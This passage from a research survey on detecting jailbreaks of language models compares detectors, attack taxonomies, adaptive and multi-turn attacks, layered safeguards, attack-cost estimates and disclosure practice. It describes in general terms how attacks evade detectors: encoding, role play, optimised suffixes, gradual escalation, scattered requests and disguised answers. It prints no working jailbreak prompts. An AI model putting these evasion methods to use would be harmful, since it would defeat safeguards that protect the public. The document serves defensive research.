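A shared trace also gives attackers a single target. A middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports a similar failure for HiddenDetect, which looks for a refusal direction in selected layers. HiddenDetect caught almost nothing when the attacker knew how it worked, and 90% of the attempts on Vicuna 7B both escaped detection and produced a harmful answer.

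The same paper argues that a detector should follow a prompt through all the layers, because an attacker could move the harmful signal to a layer that nobody is monitoring. Its detector, MTK, compares each prompt with known prompts at every layer. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and drift towards harmless ones as they pass through the layers. MTK needs no jailbreaks for training and had an average AUC of 0.94 across ten attacks on Llama 2 7B. On Vicuna 7B, it also caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it. However, Tehabsim and colleagues found that its performance can collapse at a slightly stricter threshold.

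## Testing a detector on combinations and on attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far give a detector one listed technique at a time. Real attackers can combine several techniques in one message and change the message when it fails.

### Why combinations strain a list

The 31 techniques in the taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues can form 465 pairs and 4,495 triples, or 930 pairs and 26,970 triples if order matters. Order can matter a great deal to a detector. If a reader of the crime novel writes a whole speech to the detective in Morse code, the role play is hidden, but it stays visible if only the question is in Morse code.

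Composite attacks, which combine two or more techniques, are also the norm. Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of the students' dialogues several labels. Role play appeared in 331 composite attacks, while no technique appeared alone in more than 51 dialogues.

There are three main ways to represent a combination:

| Representation | Entries needed for 31 techniques | Record of a role play with the question in Morse code | What it loses |
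|---|---|---|---|
| A category of its own | One for all combinations, or 465 for every pair | "Composite" | Which techniques are present, unless each pair has its own entry |
| Several labels | 31 | Role play; encoding | Which part of the message each technique changes |
| A rule for joining parts | 31, with a role for each | Role play around an encoded question | Simplicity, since annotators have to agree on the structure too |

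Wu and colleagues put composite prompts in a single category. On one model, Qwen2.5 14B, these prompts succeeded 42.9% of the time before any optimisation, compared with 16.7% to 31.6% for six other types. That lead could be partly chance, since each type had only about 19 prompts on average. The figures also measure attack success rather than detection, and the category does little to help a developer choose new training examples. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps the one-leaf rule of version 0.7 and classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism, so the record omits the other techniques.

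*PIAtlas* breaks some older categories into parts. For example, it treats "text continuation", one of the ten patterns in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, as an opening for the model to continue, often combined with a story. A basic technique in one taxonomy can therefore be a combination in another, and the number of possible pairs depends on how finely a taxonomy divides techniques.

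The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, divides 67 techniques into 23 core strategies (which carry the harmful request), 21 additions (such as a persona), 17 transformations (such as an encoding) and 6 follow-up messages. Its rule is that an attack has one core strategy, any number of compatible additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. These restrictions still allow more than 100 million variants. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) showed that writing attacks in a formal language also lets a program search for new combinations.

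Several labels are probably enough for counting attacks, but generating test cases requires something closer to a rule, because labels alone don't show which techniques make sense together or how to arrange them.

### The argument that covering the parts is enough

Nobody can collect good examples of every triple, so it would help defenders greatly if examples of the 31 techniques were enough. The argument that they are has three premises:

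1. New attacks are mostly recombinations of known techniques.
2. Each technique stays recognisable when an attacker combines it with others.
3. The detector has learned to recognise the techniques, not whole prompts.

The first premise has the most support. Iyer and colleagues estimated that only about 18% of newly reported attacks add something their taxonomy lacked. FAR.AI took most of its 67 techniques from public sources, and combinations of them defeated two of the four flagship models in its main comparison, so an attacker doesn't always need a new idea. FAR.AI also compared random combinations with ones chosen by an experienced tester. The tester's combinations worked far more often, but both sets tended to succeed on the same pairings of model and harm type, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings. The tester seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently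 instead of finding different ones.

However, FAR.AI's toolkit could produce only recombinations, so its results can't show what share of future attacks will be recombinations. An attack that fits an existing leaf may be a new variant of a single technique rather than a recombination. The remaining 18% is also large for a defender who has to stop nearly every attack.

The second premise is the weakest, because an encoding can hide everything inside it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all harmful prompts encoded in Base64, and it would presumably have missed an encoded role play just as often.

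*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna 7B caught 89% of plain harmful requests but only 22% of the same requests followed by a suffix that a program had found. A filter that flags improbable text caught every prompt with the suffix, because the suffix looked unlike normal text. An attack can therefore still be detected if only one part of it is recognisable, as long as some detector checks for that part. The probe's success also depends on the protected model, since a similar probe on Llama 2 still caught 93% of the prompts with the suffix.

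The third premise is doubtful for many detectors. Fomin's results suggest that detectors often learn features of particular datasets. Shen and colleagues found that slightly rewording blocked prompts made many of them work again. FAR.AI expected developers to have patched well-known prompts, so it mostly wrote new ones that used the same underlying mechanism.

A detector that learns the techniques may also flag harmless messages, as Sangfor's did with role play, because most of the techniques are harmless on their own. Suppose a developer builds a separate detector for each of the 31 techniques, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and blocks a message if any of them flags it. If their false alarms are independent, the system will block 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%, of harmless messages. Keeping the total at 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.03% for each detector, which would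 probably make them miss more attacks.

### When the arithmetic fails

If a detector's misses on different techniques are independent, each technique added to an attack gives the defender another chance to catch it. For example, a detector that misses 2% of role plays and 2% of messages in Morse code would miss only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of messages that contain both.

Misses may not be independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the chance that two safeguards both miss the same input, and the formula works equally well for two techniques that a detector could notice:

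P(both missed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 2%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.04% to 0.63%, about 16 times the rate expected if the misses were independent. A correlation of 1 raises it to 2%. Correlation alone can't make the composite harder to detect than either technique by itself.

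Interference can, because it changes p₁ and p₂. Suppose the reader puts most of the detective's speech into Morse code and explains that the detective has intercepted a telegram. The encoding hides the role play, so the detector now misses the role play 95% of the time. The story makes the Morse code seem natural, so the detector misses the encoding 40% of the time. Even if these misses are independent, the detector misses 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of such messages, which is 950 times the original prediction.

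### A fair test of the argument

A fair test would extend the held-out designs described earlier:

1. Write attacks that each use exactly one technique, with the same payloads for every technique. Write harmless prompts that use the same techniques, alone and in pairs.
2. Train the detector on the single-technique attacks and some of the harmless prompts.
3. Fix a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1% on separate harmless prompts, including pairs.
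4. Measure the miss rate for each technique on new single-technique attacks.
5. Test the detector on every sensible pair, in both orders where possible, and compare each miss rate with the product of the two separate rates.
6. Train a second detector on pairs as well, and test it on new examples of them. If it does much better, the first detector's problem was unfamiliarity. If it does equally badly, one technique may be hiding the other.

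The comparison in step 5 should be made separately for each payload. Suppose a detector always catches half of the payloads and misses the other half 4% of the time, whichever technique the attacker uses. The average miss rate for each technique is 2%, so multiplying the averages predicts a joint rate of 0.04%. The expected joint rate is actually 0.08%, even though neither technique interferes with the other.

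Very good detectors are also hard to test this way. If an evaluator tries 300 composite prompts and the detector catches them all, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.04%, the evaluator would need about 7,500 prompts without a miss. Testing techniques that the detector misses 20% of the time would be more informative, because the predicted miss rate for a pair is then 4%, and 500 prompts should produce about 20 misses.

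No published study seems to have run this full test, though a few results come close. After training on a single simpler attack, the probes in *BASIS* ranked every example of a combined prompt injection above every clean input. That supports the argument, but a perfect ranking leaves no misses to compare with a prediction. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector MTK caught only 0.2% of attempts on Llama 3 that joined a fixed template to a suffix found by a program. That looks like a failure on a combination, but MTK's results on the template and the suffix separately would be needed to show that combining the two caused it.

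### Attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can also spread a combination of techniques over a conversation. A reader might discuss the detective's methods, then the suspects' alibis, and finally ask which alibi is false. The reader never asks for the murderer's name, so a detector that checks one message at a time may flag nothing.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested how well GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, handles this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. GradSafe computes how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". For harmful requests, these changes tend to point in a similar direction, so GradSafe checks whether a prompt's changes match that direction. The researchers applied it to a sliding window of the user's messages and kept the highest score in each conversation.

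On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector distinguished Li and colleagues' 537 human-written attacks from 183 harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.98. But a model had written the harmless conversations, which were mostly short and about subjects such as cooking and travel. Against 2,000 real conversations about as long as the attacks, the AUC fell to 0.76. A threshold chosen on the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

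On real traffic, the detector worked better reading one message at a time than reading several together, apparently because the harmless messages diluted the signal. This somewhat supports the second premise, since many human attackers seem to be detectable from a single message. But an automated attack that escalates gradually was not. In 149 successful attack conversations, averaging about three user messages, the single-message AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. With longer windows, the detector ranked these attacks below ordinary conversations. The attack's messages stayed close to harmless ones until the model gave the harmful answer, even though the program had not adapted to the detector.

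The detector that Sheta and colleagues tested reads only the user's messages, so that it can act before the model answers. Reading the answers too would give it more information, but it could then act only after the model had written something. The results also depend on which model the detector protects. On Qwen2.5 7B, detection was close to guessing, and reading the full history became the best setting.

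Detectors built for conversations may do better. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that condenses each turn into a short numerical summary. A second component is trained to read the sequence of summaries and return to the details of a turn when needed. The detector had an F1 score of 93.9% on 14,038 conversations, about 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7, and half that model's false positive rate. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company. An overall F1 score also doesn't show how the detector would handle a conversational tactic absent from its training data.

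There is also a less alarming view of long attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites research that finds multi-turn jailbreaks roughly equivalent to repeated single-turn attempts. The chance of success after k attempts follows

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

where A is the ceiling, B is the distance from the ceiling at the start, and c sets how quickly success approaches it. If A and B are both 60% and c is 0.5, the chance is 24% after one attempt and 55% after five. On this view, a detector should look mainly for persistence, and every retry gives it another chance. That fits a user who keeps rephrasing a refused question, but not one who escalates gradually without being refused.

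A taxonomy can record the number of turns separately from the technique, as Zhou and colleagues do. Role play over six turns is still role play, but evaluators need to test it separately from role play in one message.

### Why a fixed test set can't replace an adaptive attacker

A fixed test set measures how often a detector misses attacks written without seeing the detector's responses, but an adaptive attacker needs only one attack to get through. If a detector misses 1% of attacks and an attacker tries 100 sufficiently different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The attacker can then reuse that prompt, perhaps with many payloads, so the 1% figure no longer describes the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts.

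*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* shows how much a detector's results depend on the attacker. The filter that caught every prompt with the fixed suffix caught none of 100 prompts from a search program that combined ordinary English sentences. A guard model, a classifier that checks both prompts and answers, cut that program's success rate on Vicuna 7B from 74% to 3%. But a different automated attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard, with a thirtieth of the search budget. Even a test with one adaptive attacker is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do against another.

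In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Defenders' two main replies are to combine several defences and to try to make attacks laborious rather than impossible.

### Layered defences

Layering safeguards helps when one catches what another misses, but predicting a stack's performance from each safeguard's separate results can be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* attacked seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, first separately and then as a stack. The prediction from the separate results assumes that an attack gets through the stack only if it got through every safeguard separately, and that the stack refuses every harmless prompt that any one safeguard refuses.

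| Stack | Attack success, predicted | Attack success, measured | Harmless prompts refused, predicted | Harmless prompts refused, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 56% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 60% | 83% |

The six-layer stack blocked more attacks than its best layer, which let through 65%, but fewer than the layers' separate results implied. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. Adding the six layers to the guard model gave no measurable extra protection, since the guard alone let through only 3% of attacks. It did make the system much less useful than the guard alone, which led to refusals of 26% of the harmless prompts. The full stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no safeguard refused on its own, because some layers changed the input that later layers received.

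These results come from small, old models and a stack of safeguards that mostly hardly affected the attack, so they don't show that layering fails in general. No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, and much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. The lesson for a developer is to attack the assembled system and measure its refusals directly. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) studies combinations of safeguards within and across stages of a pipeline. It builds the second check into its method by discarding combinations that harm usefulness too much before testing the rest against attacks.

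### The cost of an attack

A defence that attackers can eventually break may still be useful if breaking it takes long enough. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK government's AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading system it tested. But the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributes such gains to investment in safeguards, and found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance.

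In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimated the cost of breaking four flagship models. FAR.AI generated 1,000 random combinations of its 67 techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In each domain, FAR.AI first tried every combination on eight requests. It tried those that worked on at least half of them on 24 more, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 on the full set of 72. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any domain.

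| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The basic calculation of the cost of finding a working jailbreak divides the cost of testing one combination by the share of combinations that work. The published figures imply a testing cost of about $4 per combination for Grok and $5 for Gemini, though FAR.AI also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another. For the other two models, FAR.AI found no working jailbreaks among 1,000 combinations. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so FAR.AI could calculate only a lower bound on the cost.

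The difference between the models is so large that it would probably remain even if the counts were considerably wrong. FAR.AI's automated evaluators missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be real jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. According to FAR.AI, the two strongest models benefited from more than a year of work on layered defences. This is encouraging for layering, though the comparison can't isolate its effect.

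The dollar figures are less useful as estimates of what a real attacker would pay. They are based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit but chooses combinations at random. The tester's choices worked 77% of the time on Grok, compared with 6% for random ones, so a skilled attacker could pay much less. More importantly, FAR.AI left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower bound on the cost of one kind of search, and an adaptive attacker might find a jailbreak for less.

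The cost of an attack can also protect a system indirectly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that security staff may notice repeated attempts. It adds that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. A high cost of attacking one model therefore protects that model's developer more than it protects the public.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models against single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. In November 2026, it reported that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon, both newer models. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 49 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. A service that judged each message separately would allow all of those attempts, but one that linked a user's failed attempts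 could step in much earlier.

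## Noticing a new technique and revising the list

Keeping a taxonomy current takes six steps. Someone has to notice an unfamiliar attack, confirm that it works and is new, name it, place it in the taxonomy, retrain the detector, and publish the change. The order can vary. A company can retrain its detector within a day of confirming an attack, while a public list may not add it for months, if ever.

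### Noticing an unfamiliar source of attacks

Most detectors judge one prompt at a time. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* proposes an alarm that examines a run of attack prompts and asks whether any known source could have produced them. A source here is one attack method used against one model, such as GCG against Llama 2. The alarm works in six steps:

1. Record the protected model's activations for each prompt and compress them to at most 32 numbers.
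2. For each known source, measure how far the prompt lies from that source's average, allowing for how much its prompts normally vary.
3. Compare this distance with those of n calibration prompts, which are examples from the same source set aside for the purpose. The result is a conformal p-value: p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).
4. For each source, average −log p (using natural logarithms) over the last ten prompts.
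5. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that best explains the prompts.
6. Raise an alarm if this figure reaches a threshold three times in a row.

Suppose the publisher of the crime novel knows two sources, role play and Morse code, and has 99 calibration prompts for each. A reader then sends ten questions as text drawn as a picture. All ten lie farther from the role-play average than any of the 99 role-play prompts, so each has a p-value of 1/100. The questions are a little closer to the Morse code average. For five of them, one of the 99 Morse code prompts is at least as far from that average, and for the other five, nine are.

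| Known source | p-values of the ten questions | Average of −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 0.01 for all ten | 4.61 |
| Morse code | 0.02 for five, 0.10 for five | 3.11 |

The smaller average is 3.11, above the threshold of 2.556 in the study's main test. If it stays above the threshold after each of the next two questions, the alarm goes off. If the reader had sent ordinary Morse code instead, the role-play average would still have been high, but the Morse average would have been about 1, and the alarm would not have gone off. If the other messages are ordinary, at least five of the ten must lie farther out than every calibration prompt to trigger the alarm, so a single odd message can't set it off.

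The researchers tested the alarm on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, withholding each of eleven sources in turn. Halfway through each stream of 1,000 prompts, the attacks switched from a known source to the withheld one. The alarm detected 45.8% of the unseen sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but the old source influences its results for longer after a switch. The 95% confidence intervals, 34–63% and 49–79%, overlap because there were only eleven sources. Neither version raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams that came from a single known source.

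The alarm missed more than half of the new sources, even after 500 prompts from each. It did worst on sources that resembled a known one, and the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98. It is therefore best at detecting the attacks most likely to need a new category.

The alarm can also add protection to an existing detector. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B, the system escalated every prompt that followed an alarm, for example by sending it to a stricter review. On its own, the detector MTK stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and PromptGuard 2 stopped 30.4%. Adding either version of the alarm raised these figures by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points. Of every 100 additional prompts escalated, five to eight were successful attacks. The calculation assumes that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

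The method also relies on prompts arriving in runs from a single source. When the attacker alternated between an unseen and a known source every three prompts, the alarm detected only 8% of the unseen runs, compared with 45% when each run lasted 12 prompts. Switching between known sources every five prompts caused false alarms in 61% of streams. On a busy service, messages from many people arrive mixed together, so an operator would probably have to run the alarm separately for each account.

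The test streams contained only attacks, but ordinary traffic includes harmless messages, which might also look unlike every known attack. An operator would first have to pick out the likely attacks, using a detector that could miss the new technique. Most of the eleven sources are attack programs, which are closer to generation methods than to techniques, so an alarm could mean only that a new program is producing an old technique.

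### Confirming that an attack is new

Sangfor, whose commercial detector was mentioned earlier, relies on people to notice new techniques because, according to Ming and colleagues, techniques vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. Its security staff collect new ones from customer feedback, internal exercises, recent papers and online forums.

The company does search automatically for new kinds of harmful content. A program measures how much each conversation differs from the ten most similar examples in the detector's training data. It keeps conversations more unusual than 99% of that data and groups similar ones. Once a group has 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. The minimum saves staff time but delays review of rare cases. A harmful subject that came up once a week would take about seven months to reach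 staff.

Confirming a new technique involves checking whether the attack works, preferably with several payloads, and whether the existing test cases would have revealed the weakness.

Ming and colleagues keep a person at this step because it makes the system harder to poison with misleading examples. The weekly self-training described earlier has no such safeguard.

### Naming and placing it

Matching tactics by name is unreliable because people describe the same trick in many ways. *WildTeaming at Scale* tried to solve this in 2024 by comparing definitions instead. The researchers read about 200 prompts from real conversations and defined 35 tactics by hand. They then used GPT-4 to identify known tactics and propose new ones in each of 16,854 prompts, with a definition and the relevant excerpt for each tactic. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, or about six per prompt. A program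 grouped mentions with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

The method found tactics that earlier lists had missed, such as hiding a harmful request in humour. But its 5,688 clusters are far too many for a usable taxonomy, and the number depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one. The two collections of conversations that supplied the prompts produced 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately. Their sum is only 741 more than the combined total, so few clusters seem to occur in both collections. Many clusters are probably rare, or slight variants of others.

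Later systems have automated collecting techniques more than organising them. Iyer and colleagues left most of the extracting and matching to a model but designed the hierarchy themselves. Sangfor's system has a model describe each new technique as a set of rules for rewriting text, but it uses those rules to generate training data, not to place the technique in a taxonomy.

An alarm like the one above could help place a new technique, because it also identifies the nearest known source. In the publisher's case, that was Morse code, which suggests the encoding and obfuscation family. A person would still have to check, since two attacks can produce similar activations for different reasons. If the publisher's tests include nothing like text drawn as a picture, the technique should have its own leaf in that family.

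### Retraining from a few examples

A defender who has just noticed a technique may have only one or two examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a detector can learn from so few examples. They gave a language model one successful attack from each of six strategies and had it write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy in the same style but with different payloads. They then fine-tuned a detector, Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and on harmless prompts from real users.

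This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks using altered versions of those strategies by a factor of more than 15. To alter the cipher strategy, for example, the team trained the detector on two other codes and tested it on Morse code. When the team trained the detector on the original examples alone, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it used all the imitations. The detector refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

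Peng and colleagues assume that the company can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, so their experiment doesn't test this step, which is the hardest. They also warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm, because the company learns from attacks that have already worked. The altered attacks also came from the researchers rather than from attackers responding to the updated detector.

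*AdaptiveGuard*, from 2025, also tries to detect new attacks. It flags unfamiliar prompts and then trains on them. It learned to block some template-based attacks after two updates, but more complex attacks took longer and often remained harder to block. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six new threats, it flagged 20% to 60% of the prompts for four of them. It flagged none of the prompts for the other two, both kinds of misinformation, because those prompts looked ordinary.

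Sangfor's own system needs a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. Several language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat an unusual form as a sign of harm. The system discards some of the prompts that the current detector already handles well and trains a new version. What happens next depends on the new version's F1 score:

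- If it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one, the company can release it.
- If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new training data.
- In any other case, the detector gets an extra round of training, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms.

After two failures, a person takes over. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats mentioned earlier. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples also handle poorly.

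The harmless examples matter because they reduce false positives. After the role-play update, the detector flagged 1.7% of harmless role-play prompts, down from two thirds, and still caught 97.7% of the harmful ones.

The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so a detector could lose a few points on an old threat in every round and still pass each time. That didn't happen in the first six updates. The score on classical Chinese, the first threat added, was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth.

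The time per round also excludes the time before anyone noticed the threat. Still, retraining is no longer the slow part for a company with this kind of system. Retraining also doesn't depend on the taxonomy, so the company can update its detector before anyone has decided how to classify the technique.

### How maintained catalogues change

Public catalogues have reason to change more slowly, because other people build tests and reports around their entries. MITRE ATLAS, the US nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, changes fastest of the main ones. Its *Updates* (2025) lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, one to seven months apart. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a move to monthly releases and a new process for outside submissions.

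ATLAS also records how much evidence supports each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. These labels let the editors add a technique early without implying that criminals already use it.

However, ATLAS's frequent releases do little to track new jailbreaks, because it treats jailbreaking as a single technique. MITRE D3FEND, a related catalogue, reproduces the entry as *LLM Jailbreak*. It describes nine common strategies, including role play and obfuscation, but gives none of them its own identifier. ATLAS could therefore accommodate almost any new jailbreak without adding an entry. A developer who labels attacks with ATLAS identifiers can count jailbreaks but can't tell whether those using ciphers are becoming more common.

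OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes an even coarser list of ten risks for language-model applications. The 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Because the list is limited to ten entries, adding a risk means merging or dropping another. NIST's taxonomy gives more detail on jailbreaks but changes slowly.

The table also includes ATT&CK, the older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems that MITRE modelled ATLAS on. The version number for ATLAS comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and monthly releases have probably superseded it.

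| Catalogue | Recent version | Interval | How it handles change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 5.4.0, February 2026 | Monthly since spring 2026 | Takes outside submissions, rates the evidence, and notes the former names of renamed entries |
| OWASP list | 2025 edition | More than a year between the 2023 and 2025 editions | Keeps to ten entries |
| NIST taxonomy | March 2025 | 14 months between the first two editions | Restructures in new editions and leaves corrections to them |
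| MITRE ATT&CK | 20, October 2026 | About six months | Numbers content changes and corrections separately |

ATT&CK is the most useful model for splitting and retiring entries. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Version History*, the main version number changes with regular content releases and the number after the point changes for small corrections, so readers can tell whether an update might affect old labels. The April 2026 release split a large category called Defense Evasion. MITRE had published its reasons in March, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). With the release, it provided guidance on moving to the new categories and a machine-readable list of changes.

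MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) records that the October release restored a technique last seen nine major versions earlier. The editors of a jailbreak taxonomy should mark unused entries as retired instead of deleting them, so that they can also restore entries later.

Splitting a category affects earlier results too. If the publisher divides "encoding" into codes that the chatbot reads directly and codes that it needs a tool to decode, last year's total for encoding can still be compared with the combined total for the two new subcategories. But measuring the change in each subcategory requires relabelling last year's attacks. If the publisher also moves some attacks to another family, even the totals are no longer comparable.

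Benchmarks have a stronger reason to keep their categories fixed, since a new list of attacks can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps the taxonomy from version 0.7 and presents its whole method as a baseline for judging later versions.

### How secrecy delays a public list

A public list can include only the techniques that its editors hear about and are allowed to describe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (*AI Frontiers*, August 2026) that researchers who find a serious jailbreak often have no good way to report it. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply.

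OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that elicit help with such weapons, but participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents. A technique can therefore go into one company's detector without ever reaching a public taxonomy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. The companies also grade the severity of reports themselves.

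Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is more open. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and both authors have reported jailbreaks themselves, so they know the process well but also have an interest in changing it. The essay gives no figures for how many techniques companies keep secret or for how long, and outsiders have no obvious way to count them. Google has defended its approach by arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of attacks. Peng and colleagues' results support this for detectors, but not for removing the weakness from the model itself.

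Temporary secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working prompt before a fix lets anyone use it. But a taxonomy can include the technique without the prompt, by giving its name, a description of how it works, and perhaps a harmless example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would allow roughly this, keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. MLCommons already does something similar by publishing its categories and results but withholding its attacks, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the test.

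For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, alert every affected company at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take. They base the idea on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. Such a clearinghouse could give the editors of a taxonomy a steady supply of new techniques. The clearinghouse would need a fixed deadline for disclosure, because waiting for a complete fix could keep a technique that works on open-weight models off the list indefinitely.

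## Classifying by content and consequence instead of technique

A defender can avoid some of this work by sorting attacks according to what the user asks for or what the model produces. If the publisher's chatbot reveals the murderer, the answer contains the same name whether the reader used role play, Morse code or a trick nobody has catalogued. The publisher's list of secrets also changes more slowly than the list of ways to ask about them.

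Sorting by content doesn't by itself make a detector robust. Llama Guard 3 sorts by content, yet it missed most of the jailbreaks in Fomin's tests. The developer still has to train the detector to recognise forbidden content when it is disguised.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers using a "constitution", a written description of the content to block and the content to allow. Language models write many training examples based on these rules. The developers alter some of the examples to add variety, and include many harmless prompts and answers to limit false alarms. To cover a new kind of harm, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

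The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the model's answer as the model generated it and stopped many attacks regardless of technique, including GCG suffixes and long prompts full of invented exchanges. The other checked the user's prompt and could catch attempts to get around the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%, which made it hard to deploy widely.

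### Disguised requests and answers

An obvious objection is that an attacker can hide the content. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways to do this when they attacked the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only to someone who had also read the prompt. Suppose a reader tells the chatbot to call each suspect by the name of a flower and then asks who did it. A classifier that sees only the answer "the tulip" has no basis for blocking it.

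Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

They responded with an "exchange classifier" that processes the prompt and the answer together. It first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates each new piece of the answer in the context of everything before it. Its input would include both the reader's flower code and "the tulip". It also helps against scattered requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces when it starts to answer.

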